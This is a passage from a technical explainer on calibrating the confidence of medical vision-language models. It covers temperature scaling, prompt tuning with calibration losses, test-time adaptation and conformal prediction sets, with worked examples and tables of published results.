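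The third row can require many images when a class is rare. In the HAM10000 skin collection used by Akhtar and Tanveer, only 20 of 2,004 test images show dermatofibroma, a harmless nodule. At that rate, finding 80 examples would take about 8,000 images, most of the collection.

A hospital can save labelling work if its records already identify confirmed cases. A sample of 80 cases and 320 randomly chosen patients without the disease gives almost the same precision for the offset b as 4,000 consecutive X-rays. The hospital then has to correct b for the sample's artificially high prevalence, which requires knowing the true prevalence.

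### One temperature for every task

All of these methods need labelled images for the task. In 2023, Levine and colleagues avoided this by fitting T once on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, with the prompt "a photo of" followed by the class name. They then used the same T for every other prompt and image collection. Each model needs its own T, but a user only has to divide the model's scores by the published value.

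This worked well on photographs, where a model's best temperature hardly changed between a task with 10 classes and one with 397. The best values for two of the models, about 1.55 and 1.35, would lower the 0.88 in the X-ray example to 0.78 and 0.81.

The table gives the average expected calibration error (ECE) over three photograph collections for five of the nine models.

| Model and training data | No correction | T from ImageNet | T from the target collection |
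|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, LAION-400M | 6.3% | 2.2% | 0.9% |
| ViT-L/14, LAION-400M | 6.7% | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| ViT-L/14, LAION-2B | 3.2% | 2.4% | 0.9% |
| ResNet-50, CC12M | 26.6% | 6.2% | 3.3% |
| ResNet-50, YFCC15M | 26.7% | 7.6% | 2.6% |

The reused temperature lowered the ECE of all nine models by 25% to 80%. A temperature fitted on labels from the target collection always lowered it more, usually by a wide margin.

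### Would a reused temperature work in medicine?

The method depends on a model making roughly the same error across datasets. Zero-shot measurements by Basu and colleagues suggest that medical models don't. PLIP was about 20 percentage points overconfident on PanNuke, which a T above 1 would correct, and about 6 points underconfident on DigestPath, which would need a T below 1. Both datasets consist of tissue images, so fitting a separate temperature for each type of image wouldn't solve the problem.

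If a T above 1 lowered PLIP's confidence by 10 points on both collections, the model would still be 10 points overconfident on PanNuke and would be 16 points underconfident on DigestPath. The two gaps would add up to 26 points, as they did before. Any equal reduction of up to 20 points would likewise shift error from PanNuke to DigestPath without changing the total.

BiomedCLIP looks more promising on chest X-rays because it was overconfident on both collections, though by different amounts. A rough estimate of the right temperature, T, assumes that every image has the average confidence and that the other classes share the remaining probability equally. On COVIDX, which has two classes, a T of about 1.7 lowers the confidence from 95% to the accuracy of 84%. On RSNA18, which has three classes, a T of about 3.0 lowers it from 79% to the accuracy of 50%. Using the COVIDX value on RSNA18 would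 leave the model about 12 points overconfident, down from 29. Using the RSNA18 value on COVIDX would make it 11 points underconfident, about as far off as it was without correction.

These are estimates from published averages. Someone with the individual logits could compute the best T for each collection in minutes and check whether those values cluster as they did for photographs.

### Measured results on medical models

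Akhtar and Tanveer tested temperature scaling on a frozen medical model, BiomedCLIP, using hand-written prompts to sort HAM10000 images into seven skin conditions. Scaling lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) from 16.4% to 9.9%. Accuracy stayed at 56.5% because temperature scaling doesn't change which class scores highest.

The remaining error is large, considering that the test images came from the same collection as the labelled ones. The model was also a poor classifier to begin with. A program that always answered "mole" would have been more accurate, because ordinary moles make up 67% of the test images. For at least one of the seven conditions, BiomedCLIP identified no cases correctly before or after the correction.

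Sharifdeen and colleagues tested temperature scaling on many more models, but only after learning new prompts from labelled images. Those prompts had lowered many of the ECEs to between 3% and 8%, so there was less to correct. The averages below are for test images from the collections used for training.

| Model and images | Learned prompt | Learned prompt with temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|
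| BiomedCLIP, retina | 3.9% | 6.6% |
| MedCLIP, retina | 6.7% | 10.1% |
| PLIP, retina | 3.4% | 5.5% |
| QuiltNet, retina | 3.5% | 6.5% |
| BiomedCLIP, X-rays | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| MedCLIP, X-rays | 24.0% | 23.9% |
| PLIP, tissue | 7.0% | 6.4% |
| QuiltNet, tissue | 6.2% | 6.1% |

The benchmark also includes four versions of the original CLIP on retina photographs. One of them, ResNet-50, has exactly the same temperature-scaled accuracy and ECE as ViT-B/32, so one set is probably a copying error. With ResNet-50 excluded, temperature scaling raised the average ECE in eight of 11 combinations.

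On EyePACS, rescaling raised the ECE of the seven remaining retina models from between 1.4% and 3.3% to between 7.2% and 8.0%, a strange result for a method designed to improve probabilities. Such a uniform error suggests a problem with the fitting. The labelled images used to choose T may have had a different mix of grades from the test images.

MedCLIP gave the classes nearly equal probabilities on the COVIDX X-rays. A small T should correct this, but temperature scaling lowered the ECE by only 0.04 points. The right temperature would have been about 0.003, and the search may never have tried values that low. These results show that temperature scaling can fail in practice, but they are weak evidence about what a well-fitted temperature could achieve.

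When Sharifdeen and colleagues moved the learned prompts to other collections, the average ECE was lower with temperature scaling in six of the 12 combinations and higher in the other six. For QuiltNet on tissue, ECE rose from 28.2% to 36.7%. Accuracy changed too, in one case from 41.9% to 35.0%. Dividing the logits by T can't change accuracy, so something else must have differed between the runs.

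### Correcting for a new hospital without its labels

A hospital that adopts a model usually has plenty of images but few labels. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) explains that the software can compute the model's average confidence on the new images without labels, but not its accuracy. Using the accuracy measured at the original hospital is too optimistic, since models tend to do worse on images from elsewhere.

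One group of methods reweights the labelled images from the original hospital so that they resemble the new hospital's. Suppose patients over 60 account for 20% of the images at the first hospital and 60% at the second. Each labelled image of an older patient gets a weight of 3, each of the others gets 0.5, and the software fits the temperature T to the weighted sample. In practice the software has to estimate the weights from the images themselves. If a type of image makes up 0.1% of the first collection and 20% of the second, its weight is 200, and a few X-rays may determine T. Dong and colleagues criticise reweighting for this instability.

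Expectation Consistency Loss (ECL) retrains the classifier on labelled images from the old source and unlabelled images from the new one. A second output layer, trained on the old labels, estimates the true probability of each class for each image. ECL then groups images by the classifier's confidence, compares the average estimate in each group between the two sources, and penalises any difference. If images with a confidence of 0.80 have an average estimated probability of 0.78 at the old source and 0.60 at the new one, training pushes the classifier to give the two sets different confidence scores.

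Dong and colleagues compared ECL with earlier methods on digits. They used two of three collections as labelled sources and the third as the target. MNIST and USPS contain handwritten digits, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers. These are the ECEs for the smallest network:

| Method | MNIST | USPS | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 27.3% | 22.9% | 61.9% |
| Temperature fitted on the sources | 27.7% | 22.7% | 61.3% |
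| TransCal (reweighting) | 26.9% | 21.8% | 63.7% |
| DRL (training for unfavourable shifts) | 22.3% | 15.5% | 23.7% |
| PseudoCal (blended images as a stand-in for the target) | 9.1% | 8.9% | 52.4% |
| ECL | 8.5% | 8.1% | 21.5% |
| Training with target labels | 0.3% | 1.5% | 1.0% |

A temperature fitted on the source data barely helped. PseudoCal did nearly as well as ECL on the handwritten digits but failed on the house numbers, where even ECL left an error of over 20%.

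All the methods in the table that adapt to new images without labels assume that a given image has the same class probabilities in the original and new data. That is reasonable for digits, since an image of a 7 has the same label in any collection. In medicine, a change in prevalence or in the definition of the disease breaks the assumption, and the resulting change in the probabilities can't be measured from unlabelled images. ECL also changes the classifier's weights, so a hospital couldn't apply it as it stands to a frozen model. Reweighted temperature scaling could work with a frozen model, but Dong and colleagues did not test it on CLIP-style models or medical images.

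A small labelled sample may be more useful. If a model is right about 70% of the time, 200 randomly chosen X-rays from the new hospital are enough to estimate its accuracy to within about 6 percentage points. They are also enough to fit a rough temperature, but at 2% prevalence they would include only about four cases of the disease, too few to fit an offset.

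## Learning prompts from a few labelled images

Temperature scaling can correct a model's confidence but does not change its accuracy. When zero-shot accuracy is too low, as it was for BiomedCLIP on RSNA18, the usual next step is prompt tuning. This replaces the words around the class name with vectors learned from a few labelled images, often 8 or 16 per class.

### From words to learned vectors

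Before a prompt enters the text encoder, the software looks up a vector for each word or word fragment. "A photo of a" becomes four vectors, followed by those of the class name. CoOp (Context Optimization), a widely used tuning method, keeps the class name and treats the other vectors as adjustable numbers:

1. The software places the adjustable vectors in front of each class name.
2. The text encoder turns each sequence into a class embedding, and the software computes logits and probabilities for the labelled images as usual.
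3. It calculates the cross-entropy from the probability given to each image's correct class.
4. It works out how each adjustable number affected this penalty and changes all of them slightly to reduce it.

These steps repeat many times, while both encoders and the logit scale stay fixed. Basu and colleagues adjusted only about 0.1% of each model's parameters and got their best results with 16 vectors. The learned vectors needn't correspond to real words.

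A classifier whose prompts were learned from labelled images is no longer zero-shot. The method still needs few labels. For five grades of retinopathy, 8 photographs per grade comes to 40, and 16 per grade comes to 80.

Learning prompts from a few labelled images can raise accuracy a great deal. In MVC-Bench, Sharifdeen and colleagues raised the average accuracy of CLIP ViT-B/16 on retina photographs from 8.6% to 69.2%, and that of QuiltNet on tissue images from 56.4% to 86.7%. But when Basu and colleagues tuned BiomedCLIP's prompt on 8 images per class, its accuracy on COVIDX fell from 84.4% to 80.1%.

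Tuning also weakens a main attraction of zero-shot models, the ability to add a class by typing its name. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* tested this on 11 image collections, mostly of everyday photographs, by learning a prompt from some of the classes and using it for the others. On the new classes, CoOp had an accuracy of 68.3% and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 12.5%, compared with 74.3% and 4.4% for the hand-written prompt. A hospital that has learned a prompt for pneumonia and effusion should therefore test it again before using it for a third disease.

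### Why training can inflate confidence

Cross-entropy keeps falling after the model has classified every training image correctly. With two classes, it is 0.127 when the correct logit is ahead by 2, 0.018 when it is ahead by 4 and 0.0003 when it is ahead by 8. Training therefore tends to keep widening the gap between the logits. If the learned prompt fits all 16 training images per class, confidence on those images can approach 1, even if the model classifies only 80% of new images correctly.

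Murugesan, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Calibration of Large Vision-Language Adapters*, trace the problem to the range of the logits, meaning the largest minus the smallest. Earlier work on conventional classifiers had blamed the length of the logit vector, the square root of the sum of the squared logits. Three sets of invented logits show why the length is a poor guide:

| Logits | Length | Range | Confidence |
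|---|---|---|---|
| 30, 28, 25 | 48.1 | 5 | 0.88 |
| 40, 38, 35 | 65.3 | 5 | 0.88 |
| 32, 28, 22 | 47.9 | 10 | 0.98 |

Adding 10 to every logit makes the logit vector longer without changing the probabilities. Spreading the logits out raises the confidence, even if the vector gets slightly shorter.

Murugesan and colleagues used CoOp to learn prompts from 16 photographs per ImageNet class, then tested them on four collections that differ from ImageNet, including one of sketches. CoOp raised the average expected calibration error (ECE) from 7.2% to 11.0% for CLIP's ResNet-50 version and from 4.8% to 6.6% for ViT-B/16. Accuracy rose by only 0.2 and 1.3 percentage points, respectively. Across the adaptation methods they examined, worse calibration was associated with wider logit ranges, while the logit vectors became shorter.

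Basu and colleagues offer a different explanation for medical models. They found that tuning made the class prompts' embeddings more similar, and that training methods that produced more similar embeddings had higher ECEs. About 22% of the tuned model's errors had a confidence between 0.9 and 1.

Even a well-calibrated model can produce a figure similar to that 22%. Suppose 60% of a model's predictions have a confidence of about 0.95 and, as good calibration implies, 5% of these are wrong. These errors affect 3% of all images. If the model is wrong on 16% of images overall, 19% of its errors fall in the top confidence range.

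The similarity of the embeddings is also an uncertain cause. Wang, Li and Wei found the opposite effect on photographs, where tuning pushed the class embeddings apart, and similarity alone doesn't determine confidence. The logit range affects the probabilities more directly, so the account by Murugesan and colleagues is easier to defend.

### Tuned medical models were usually better calibrated

Ordinary prompt tuning gave a lower ECE than the hand-written prompt in eight of the ten combinations of model and collection that Basu and colleagues tested, although they write that prompt tuning increases calibration error. In their results, BiomedCLIP's ECE on RSNA18 fell from 29.5% to 7.0%. Sharifdeen and colleagues, using 16 images per class, brought it down to 8.6%, and accuracy rose from 49.7% to 63.8%.

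The two exceptions are PLIP on DigestPath, where the ECE rose from 6.1% to 9.5%, and MedCLIP on RSNA18, where it rose from 14.1% to 17.2%. MedCLIP gives all classes nearly equal probabilities, so its confidence stayed at about a third while its accuracy improved by three percentage points, and the gap between the two widened by the same amount. In MVC-Bench, tuning lowered the average ECE in 11 of 12 combinations of model and image type, and the exception was again MedCLIP on X-rays.

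The results probably differ from those on photographs because the models start with different amounts of error. CLIP's hand-written prompts are already well calibrated on photographs, so tuning has little to improve. Many of the medical models start with large errors, some of which come from prompts that match one class too well, and labelled images can correct such prompts.

Even on photographs, prompt learning harms calibration more on some datasets than on others. In *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning*, CoOp's average ECE on the classes used for training was 6.4%, compared with 3.6% for the hand-written prompt. Most of the increase came from one dataset of aircraft images, where the ECE rose from 3.0% to 25.7%. Without that dataset, the averages are 4.4% for CoOp and 3.6% for the hand-written prompt.

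The medical improvements are for test images from the same collection as the training images, and a prompt learned on one collection often did worse than a hand-written one on others. EyePACS also makes the retina results look better than they are. After tuning, all eight models had an accuracy between 73.7% and 74.6% on it, about the same as always answering "no retinopathy". They could therefore have reached their ECEs of 1.4% to 3.3% by learning little more than how common healthy eyes are. They could not have learned that from equal numbers of training images per grade, so the training sample may have had more healthy eyes than the reported 16 images per class.

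The small samples add uncertainty. When Sharifdeen and colleagues repeated the tuning on retina photographs with three random seeds, the standard deviation of the ECE was 0.25 percentage points for BiomedCLIP and 2.49 for MedCLIP. They used the same data split each time, so results might vary more if the labelled images also changed.

### Holding the logits to their zero-shot range

Murugesan and colleagues propose three ways to stop the range from growing. Two of them use the same formula. Write z for an image's logits after tuning, z⁰ for its logits with the hand-written prompts, and R and R⁰ for the two ranges. The rescaled logit for class k is

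z′ₖ = (R⁰ / R) × (zₖ − min z) + min z⁰

Suppose an X-ray has zero-shot logits of 27, 25 and 22 and tuned logits of 34, 26 and 24. The ranges are 5 and 10, so the formula halves the differences between the tuned logits and gives 27, 23 and 22. The confidence was 0.88 before tuning and 0.9996 after, and rescaling lowers it to 0.98. It stays above 0.88 because tuning also moved the second class's logit closer to the third's.

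ZS-Norm applies this formula during training. Sample-adaptive logit scaling (SaLS) applies it afterwards, to each new image. That amounts to giving every image its own temperature, here 10 / 5 = 2, without any further labels and without changing the predicted class. The third method adds a penalty to the training loss for every logit outside the zero-shot range:

penalty = λ × Σₖ [max(0, zₖ − max z⁰) + max(0, min z⁰ − zₖ)]

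In the example, only the logit of 34 lies outside the range from 22 to 27. It exceeds the upper limit by 7, and the logits of 26 and 24 add nothing, so the sum is 7. Murugesan and colleagues set the weight λ to 10.

With ResNet-50, these methods lowered CoOp's average ECE from 11.0% to 10.2% with ZS-Norm, 8.1% with the penalty and 7.8% with SaLS. The hand-written prompt's ECE was still slightly lower, at 7.2%. Shrinking the range further, to half the zero-shot range, raised the ECE with SaLS to 24.4%.

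This dependence on the zero-shot range is a problem in medicine, where the untuned model's confidence may be wrong. With the hand-written prompt, CLIP ViT-B/16 had an average confidence of at most 33% on retina photographs, which is far too low for a tuned model with an accuracy of 69%. In MVC-Bench, this model had an average ECE of 4.4% with ordinary tuning, 26.5% with ZS-Norm and 28.4% with the penalty. Some of the benchmark's ZS-Norm results are identical for different models and may be copying errors, but those for ViT-B/16 aren't among them.

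### Matching class frequencies and separating prompts

CalibPrompt, the method that Basu and colleagues developed, adds two terms to the training loss. One compares the average probability of each class with a smoothed version of the class's frequency:

L_freq = (1/K) Σ_c | p̄_c − [(1 − α)·f_c + α·(1 − f_c)/(K − 1)] |

Here K is the number of classes, p̄_c is the average probability the model gives class c, f_c is the share of images in that class, and α sets the amount of smoothing. If four of eight X-rays show pneumonia, two show effusion and two are normal, the targets with α = 0.1 are 0.475, 0.2625 and 0.2625. If the model's average probabilities are 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15, the loss is 0.083.

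The term constrains average predictions, not individual ones. A model that gives every image a probability of 1 for some class can still come close to the targets if it chooses each class about as often as it should. With 8 training images per class, every class makes up 1/K of the whole sample, so the smoothed target is 1/K for any α. Smoothing can matter only within the smaller batches used in training, where class shares vary by chance.

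The results fit this reading. MDCA, an older loss, does the same matching without smoothing. When each loss was added to cross-entropy, the two gave identical accuracy and ECE in four of six tests on tissue, and their average ECEs were 6.9% and 6.8%.

CalibPrompt's other term is the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of different class prompts:

L_sep = 1/(K(K − 1)) × Σᵢ Σ_{j≠i} uᵢ·uⱼ

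Reducing this average pushes the classes apart. But an average can hide a pair of very similar classes, as can the dispersion measure that Yoon and colleagues used.

Basu and colleagues also combined both terms with label smoothing, which trains the model towards a probability such as 0.95 for the correct class instead of 1, so the loss does not keep falling as logit differences grow. The table gives accuracy followed by ECE, both averaged over six combinations of model and collection for tissue and over two collections for BiomedCLIP.

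| Prompt | PLIP and QuiltNet, tissue | BiomedCLIP, X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 60.7%, 15.0% | 67.0%, 20.1% |
| Tuned with cross-entropy | 78.8%, 11.1% | 71.5%, 6.8% |
| Cross-entropy and frequency matching | 81.3%, 6.8% | 70.1%, 4.8% |
| Cross-entropy and both terms | 80.9%, 7.0% | 66.8%, 4.1% |
| Tuned with label smoothing | 78.0%, 8.5% | 70.4%, 14.8% |
| Label smoothing and frequency matching | 79.5%, 1.9% | 71.0%, 12.8% |
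| Label smoothing and both terms | 79.2%, 2.5% | 67.2%, 5.2% |

The gains are large, but no single method worked best for both image types. Label smoothing with frequency matching reached an ECE of 1.9% on tissue but 12.8% on X-rays. The separation term improved BiomedCLIP's calibration but removed nearly all the accuracy it had gained from tuning. The tissue average also doesn't show that PLIP's accuracy on PanNuke dropped from 66.7% to 59.5% while its ECE fell from 17.8% to 2.4%.

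The settings also varied widely, with the weight of the separation term ranging from 0.001 to 3 depending on the model and collection. A hospital with only eight labelled images per class would struggle to choose a weight, because it would need more labelled images to compare the options.

### Rewarding larger margins

Sharifdeen and colleagues found instead that their tuned models were often underconfident on retina photographs, because the correct class's logit was only slightly higher than the others. With five grades, the confidence is 0.40 if the correct grade's logit is 1 higher than each of the others, and 0.83 if it is 3 higher.

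Their remedy, Multi-Class Margin regularization (MCM), uses the differences between the correct class's logit and every other logit. For image i with correct class y, the margin over class k is

m_ik = z_iy − z_ik

and the extra loss is

L_MCM = −α·μ + β·σ²

where μ is the average of all the margins in a batch and σ² is their variance. The α term rewards larger margins, and the β term discourages uneven ones. Doubling every margin doubles μ but quadruples σ², which limits growth as long as the margins differ from each other. Sharifdeen and colleagues chose α = 0.1 and β = 0.01 on retina photographs and used these values everywhere.

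For CLIP ViT-B/16 on the retina collections, combining the reward for larger margins with the variance penalty lowered the average ECE to 3.4%, from 4.4% with ordinary tuning. Using only the margin reward raised it to 5.5%, and using only the variance penalty raised it to 6.4%.

Across the benchmark, MCM had the lowest ECE of the calibration methods in 10 of 12 combinations when the test images came from the training collection. But on tissue images it raised the ECE from 7.0% to 9.9% for PLIP and from 6.2% to 8.6% for QuiltNet. Those models tended to be overconfident, so larger margins worsened their calibration. On images from other collections, MCM had the lowest ECE in only 4 of 12 combinations.

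Even on familiar images, the advantage over ordinary tuning averaged only 0.8 percentage points and was not statistically significant (p = 0.088). One of the ten wins, MedCLIP on X-rays, also looks doubtful. MedCLIP's ECE exactly matches its adaptive calibration error for most methods, but with MCM the adaptive error is higher by exactly 5.00 points on COVIDX and 3.00 points on RSNA18. If those two ECEs contain misprinted digits, MCM did no better than ordinary tuning with MedCLIP on X-rays.

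*Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning*, by some of the same researchers, used a similar loss on photographs. It measured the margin only against the highest incorrect logit, and added a term to keep the average and spread of the class embeddings close to their original values. The method reduced CoOp's ECE on the training classes from 6.4% to 2.9%, about the same as temperature scaling (3.0%). On new classes, its ECE was 4.8%, compared with 9.5% for temperature scaling.

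### Which tuning method to use

CoOp has many successors, and most of them aim for higher accuracy. Sharifdeen and colleagues compared six methods on the four retina collections without any extra calibration loss:

| Method | What it changes | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiCroPL | Learns linked vectors for both encoders | 75.5% | 3.5% |
| CoOp | Learns vectors for the text encoder only | 69.2% | 4.4% |
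| KgCoOp | Keeps class embeddings close to those of hand-written prompts | 68.1% | 4.8% |
| MaPLe | Learns vectors for both encoders | 69.3% | 5.4% |
| PromptSRC | Keeps the tuned model's outputs close to the original's | 72.0% | 11.5% |
| ProGrad | Blocks changes that conflict with the zero-shot predictions | 66.3% | 23.1% |

PromptSRC was the second most accurate method but had more than twice the ECE of the four methods above it. A developer who looked only at accuracy could easily choose it over CoOp. ProGrad may have done poorly because it relies on CLIP's zero-shot predictions, which were worse than guessing on these photographs. But this can't be the whole explanation, because KgCoOp also stays close to the hand-written prompts and was well calibrated.

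The methods rank differently on other images. On COVIDX, HiCroPL had an ECE of 15.7%, compared with 6.4% for KgCoOp. The comparison on tissue images is harder to use because the published results for MaPLe and KgCoOp are identical on all three collections.

### Adapting to a test image without labels

Test-time prompt tuning (TPT) adjusts the prompt separately for each new image and needs no labelled images. The software makes a batch of 64 from the image by adding altered copies. It then changes the prompt vectors to reduce the entropy of the predictions, which measures how evenly the probability is spread:

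H = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

For two classes, H is 0.69 at an even split, 0.37 at probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, and 0.10 at 0.98 and 0.02. The idea is that a good prompt should give a confident answer that stays the same across the altered copies. But entropy doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct, so lowering it makes wrong predictions more confident too.

Murugesan and colleagues tested test-time prompt tuning (TPT) on 11 datasets with the ResNet-50 version of CLIP. TPT raised accuracy from 56.0% to 58.0%, but it also raised expected calibration error (ECE) from 5.0% to 11.3%. SaLS lowered the ECE to 9.3%, and C-TPT, which keeps the class embeddings spread out, reached 6.3%.

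A cleaner demonstration comes from Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty*, who looked only at images whose predicted class stayed the same after adaptation. Accuracy on these images can't change, so any rise in confidence has no improvement to justify it. They used ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that are difficult for image classifiers, and tested several adaptation methods, including some that don't learn prompts:

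| Method | Images with an unchanged prediction | Rise in confidence | Rise in ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPT | 83% | 12.9 points | 10.5 points |
| TPS | 66% | 29.7 points | 20.3 points |
| TDA | 90% | 8.8 points | 8.6 points |
| DPE | 61% | 29.5 points | 19.2 points |

Jiang and colleagues also criticise SaLS for using only the largest and smallest logits. Changing logits of 30, 28 and 25 to 30, 28 and 15 triples the range, yet the confidence barely moves. Their own method, Zero-Shot-Anchored Entropy Calibration (ZAEC), uses the entropy of the whole set of probabilities. If adaptation has lowered an image's entropy, ZAEC divides the adapted logits by the smallest temperature T ≥ 1 that satisfies

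H(softmax(z / T)) = H(softmax(z⁰))

Otherwise it leaves the prediction unchanged. Suppose the zero-shot model gives pneumonia 0.88 and effusion 0.12, and adaptation raises pneumonia to 0.98. ZAEC sets T = 2, which brings pneumonia back to 0.88. If adaptation had instead switched the prediction to effusion with 0.98 confidence, ZAEC would keep effusion but lower its confidence to 0.88.

With two classes, the logit range and the entropy both depend only on the difference between the two logits, so SaLS and ZAEC make the same correction whenever adaptation has raised the confidence. ZAEC's extra information can therefore help when the prompts list several diseases, but not when they are a single yes-or-no pair.

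Jiang and colleagues compared corrections applied after adaptation with ViT-B/16, and ZAEC had the lowest average ECE across five adaptation methods and 15 datasets. The datasets contain mostly everyday photographs, for which CLIP's zero-shot confidence is a reasonable reference. For BiomedCLIP on RSNA18, however, restoring the zero-shot entropy would remove the overconfidence that adaptation added but leave the overconfidence the model started with.

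## Prediction sets and withheld predictions

Conformal prediction produces a list of possible diagnoses for each image, called a prediction set, whereas the methods so far try to make the probability of a diagnosis more accurate. It builds the lists so that a chosen share of them, such as 90%, contain the correct diagnosis. It works with a frozen model whose probabilities are badly calibrated, but the lists will be long if the model is poor.

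### Building the list

The usual version, split conformal prediction, needs labelled images that nobody has used to train or adjust the model. Suppose a hospital has nine such X-rays and wants 80% of its lists to contain the correct diagnosis.

1. For each X-ray, the software takes the probability that the model gave to the correct class and subtracts it from 1. The result, the nonconformity score, is high when the model considered the right answer unlikely.
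2. It sorts the nine scores: 0.03, 0.07, 0.12, 0.19, 0.30, 0.38, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.92.
3. It takes the k-th smallest score as a threshold, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up, n is the number of labelled images and α is the allowed error rate. Here k is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is 0.70.
4. For a new X-ray, it lists every class with a score of at most 0.70, which means a probability of at least 0.30.

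If the model gives a new X-ray probabilities of 0.50 for pneumonia, 0.40 for effusion and 0.10 for normal, the list contains pneumonia and effusion. If the probabilities are 0.88, 0.11 and 0.01, the list contains only pneumonia. With a 90% target, the threshold would be the ninth score, 0.92, and the first X-ray's list would contain all three classes. A 95% target would require a tenth score, which doesn't exist, so every list would have to contain every class. Avoiding this at 95% requires at least 19 labelled images.

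The method works because, if the new X-ray comes from the same source as the nine labelled ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places when all ten scores are ranked. It therefore has an 8 in 10 chance of being no higher than the eighth-smallest labelled score.

The score in step 1 is called LAC, and other scores can replace it. APS adds up the probabilities from the most likely class down to the class in question, so the X-ray with probabilities of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10 has scores of 0.50, 0.90 and 1.00. RAPS is APS with an added penalty for low-ranked classes. APS makes sense only if the probabilities sum to 1, and SigLIP's separate match scores don't. *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* (Sharma and Dutta, 2026) reports that applying APS to those scores on ordinary photographs gave lists averaging 568 of 1,000 classes,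 and that applying a softmax first reduced the average to about 5.

### What the guarantee covers

For a new patient with image X and true class Y, the guarantee is

P(Y is in the list for X) ≥ 1 − α

This probability, called coverage, is an average over patients and over the labelled samples that the hospital might have drawn. With any one sample, the long-run coverage can be higher or lower than this average. For 80 labelled images and a 90% target, it will usually lie between about 83% and 96%.

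Average coverage also combines easy and hard cases. A list of every class always contains the correct one. If half of the lists include every class and coverage is 90% overall, the other half contain the correct class only 80% of the time. A doctor who sees a single diagnosis therefore can't assume that it has a 90% chance of being correct.

The guarantee holds only if the labelled images and the new ones are exchangeable, meaning that any order of the combined cases is equally likely. A random sample of a hospital's own patients meets this condition, but a change of scanner or disease frequency breaks it. If the lists contain the correct diagnosis for 98% of healthy patients and 50% of sick ones, coverage is 90% where one patient in six is sick, but 74% where half are.

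### Shorter lists

Silva-Rodríguez, Ben Ayed and Dolz (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Zero-Shot Models*, tested conformal prediction on 15 collections of mostly everyday images. With CLIP ViT-B/16, LAC and a 90% target, coverage was 89.9% and the average prediction set had 5.5 classes. Their method, Conf-OT, cut this average to 4.4 without lowering coverage. It puts the scores of all the labelled and new images into one table and rescales it until each class's total share matches its frequency among the labelled images. Most of the gain came from using those frequencies, which partly correct the equal priors built into the softmax. When the team assumed that all classes were equally common, the average fell only to 5.3.

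In a medical follow-up, *Trustworthy Few-Shot Transfer of Medical VLMs through Split Conformal Prediction*, Silva-Rodríguez, Ben Ayed and Dolz (2025) used the pathology model CONCH, the retina model FLAIR and ConVIRT on nine tasks, with an average of 16 labelled images per class. Their method, SCA-T, starts from the prompt embeddings and adjusts them on the labelled and new images together. This makes the predictions more decisive while keeping the predicted share of each class close to its share in the labelled sample.

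*LATA* (Bozorgtabar, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) used the same models and tasks. Its method links each image to the 15 most similar ones and makes the probabilities of linked images more similar. A second component, trained beforehand on other labelled data, estimates how likely the model is to be wrong. The table gives the results for LAC with a 90% coverage target. The class gap is the average distance, in percentage points, between a class's coverage and the target.

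| Method | Coverage | Average list length | Class gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal, hand-written prompts | 89.0% | 3.99 | 10.0 |
| Classifier fitted and calibrated on the same labels | 84.2% | 2.40 | 11.2 |
| Full conformal adaptation | 89.6% | 2.91 | 8.4 |
| Conf-OT | 89.9% | 3.18 | 9.1 |
| SCA-T | 89.8% | 3.30 | 7.5 |
| LATA | 90.0% | 3.07 | 6.4 |

The second row shows the mistake of setting the threshold with the same labelled images used to fit the classifier. The classifier gives the correct class a higher probability on those images than it will on new patients' images, so the threshold is too strict and too many lists omit the right answer. A hospital that has learned a prompt from 16 images per class therefore needs different labelled images to set the threshold.

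*Full conformal adaptation* avoids the problem but requires a lot of computation. According to Bozorgtabar and colleagues, this method from *Full Conformal Adaptation of Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025) refits the classifier for every possible label of a new image. In *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers*, Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu (2026) reduce the computation by first discarding unlikely classes and refitting only for the rest. They report steadier coverage than with split conformal prediction.

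Conf-OT and SCA-T adjust the scores without using individual labels, but they take the class frequencies from the labelled images alone. This treats labelled and new images differently, so the guarantee is no longer exact. The measured coverage suggests the effect is small.

Lists of about three diagnoses are of limited use when a task has only five, and list length varies widely between patients around that average. When LATA graded prostate tissue, 80% of images of the most abnormal cancer grade got a list with one class. Most images of the two middle grades got two classes, usually those two grades, which pathologists also often disagree on how to tell apart.

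### How 95% coverage can hide a missed disease

If 2% of patients have tuberculosis, a hospital could omit it from the prediction set of every patient who has it and still report 98% coverage. The test by Tong and colleagues suggests that BiomedCLIP carries this risk. About 28 of the 101 patients with tuberculosis had a tuberculosis probability below 0.02, while every healthy patient had a "normal" probability of at least 0.5. A 90% coverage target allows about 20 of the 199 prediction sets to omit the correct answer. With LAC, all 20 omissions would be for patients with tuberculosis, so coverage would be 80% for them and 100% for healthy patients.

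In a July 2026 study, Akhtar and Tanveer measured the problem by using frozen BiomedCLIP to sort HAM10000 skin images into seven conditions with a 95% target.

| Threshold | Images withheld | Overall coverage | Worst class | Average list length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for all images | 0% | 96.0% | 60.0% | 5.05 |
| One for all images, unusual images withheld | 3.6% | 94.6% | 68.8% | 4.87 |
| Localised, unusual images withheld | 3.6% | 95.9% | 68.8% | 4.28 |
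| Separate for each class | 0% | 95.6% | 93.0% | 6.16 |

Melanoma had the worst coverage when each class had its own threshold. In the other three rows, the worst class was actinic keratosis, which can turn into cancer. The test set contained 65 images of actinic keratosis, and a coverage of 68.8% would correspond to 44 correct lists out of 64. With so few images, the true coverage could be anywhere from about 57% to 79%, which is still far below 95%.

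Localised calibration gives more weight to labelled images whose embeddings are close to the new image's. It made the lists shorter but did not improve the results for actinic keratosis. Using a separate threshold for each class almost solved the problem, but the lists then named six of the seven conditions on average. For a 95% target, this method also needs at least 19 labelled cases of every class. Finding that many cases of a disease with 2% prevalence would take about 950 randomly chosen patients.

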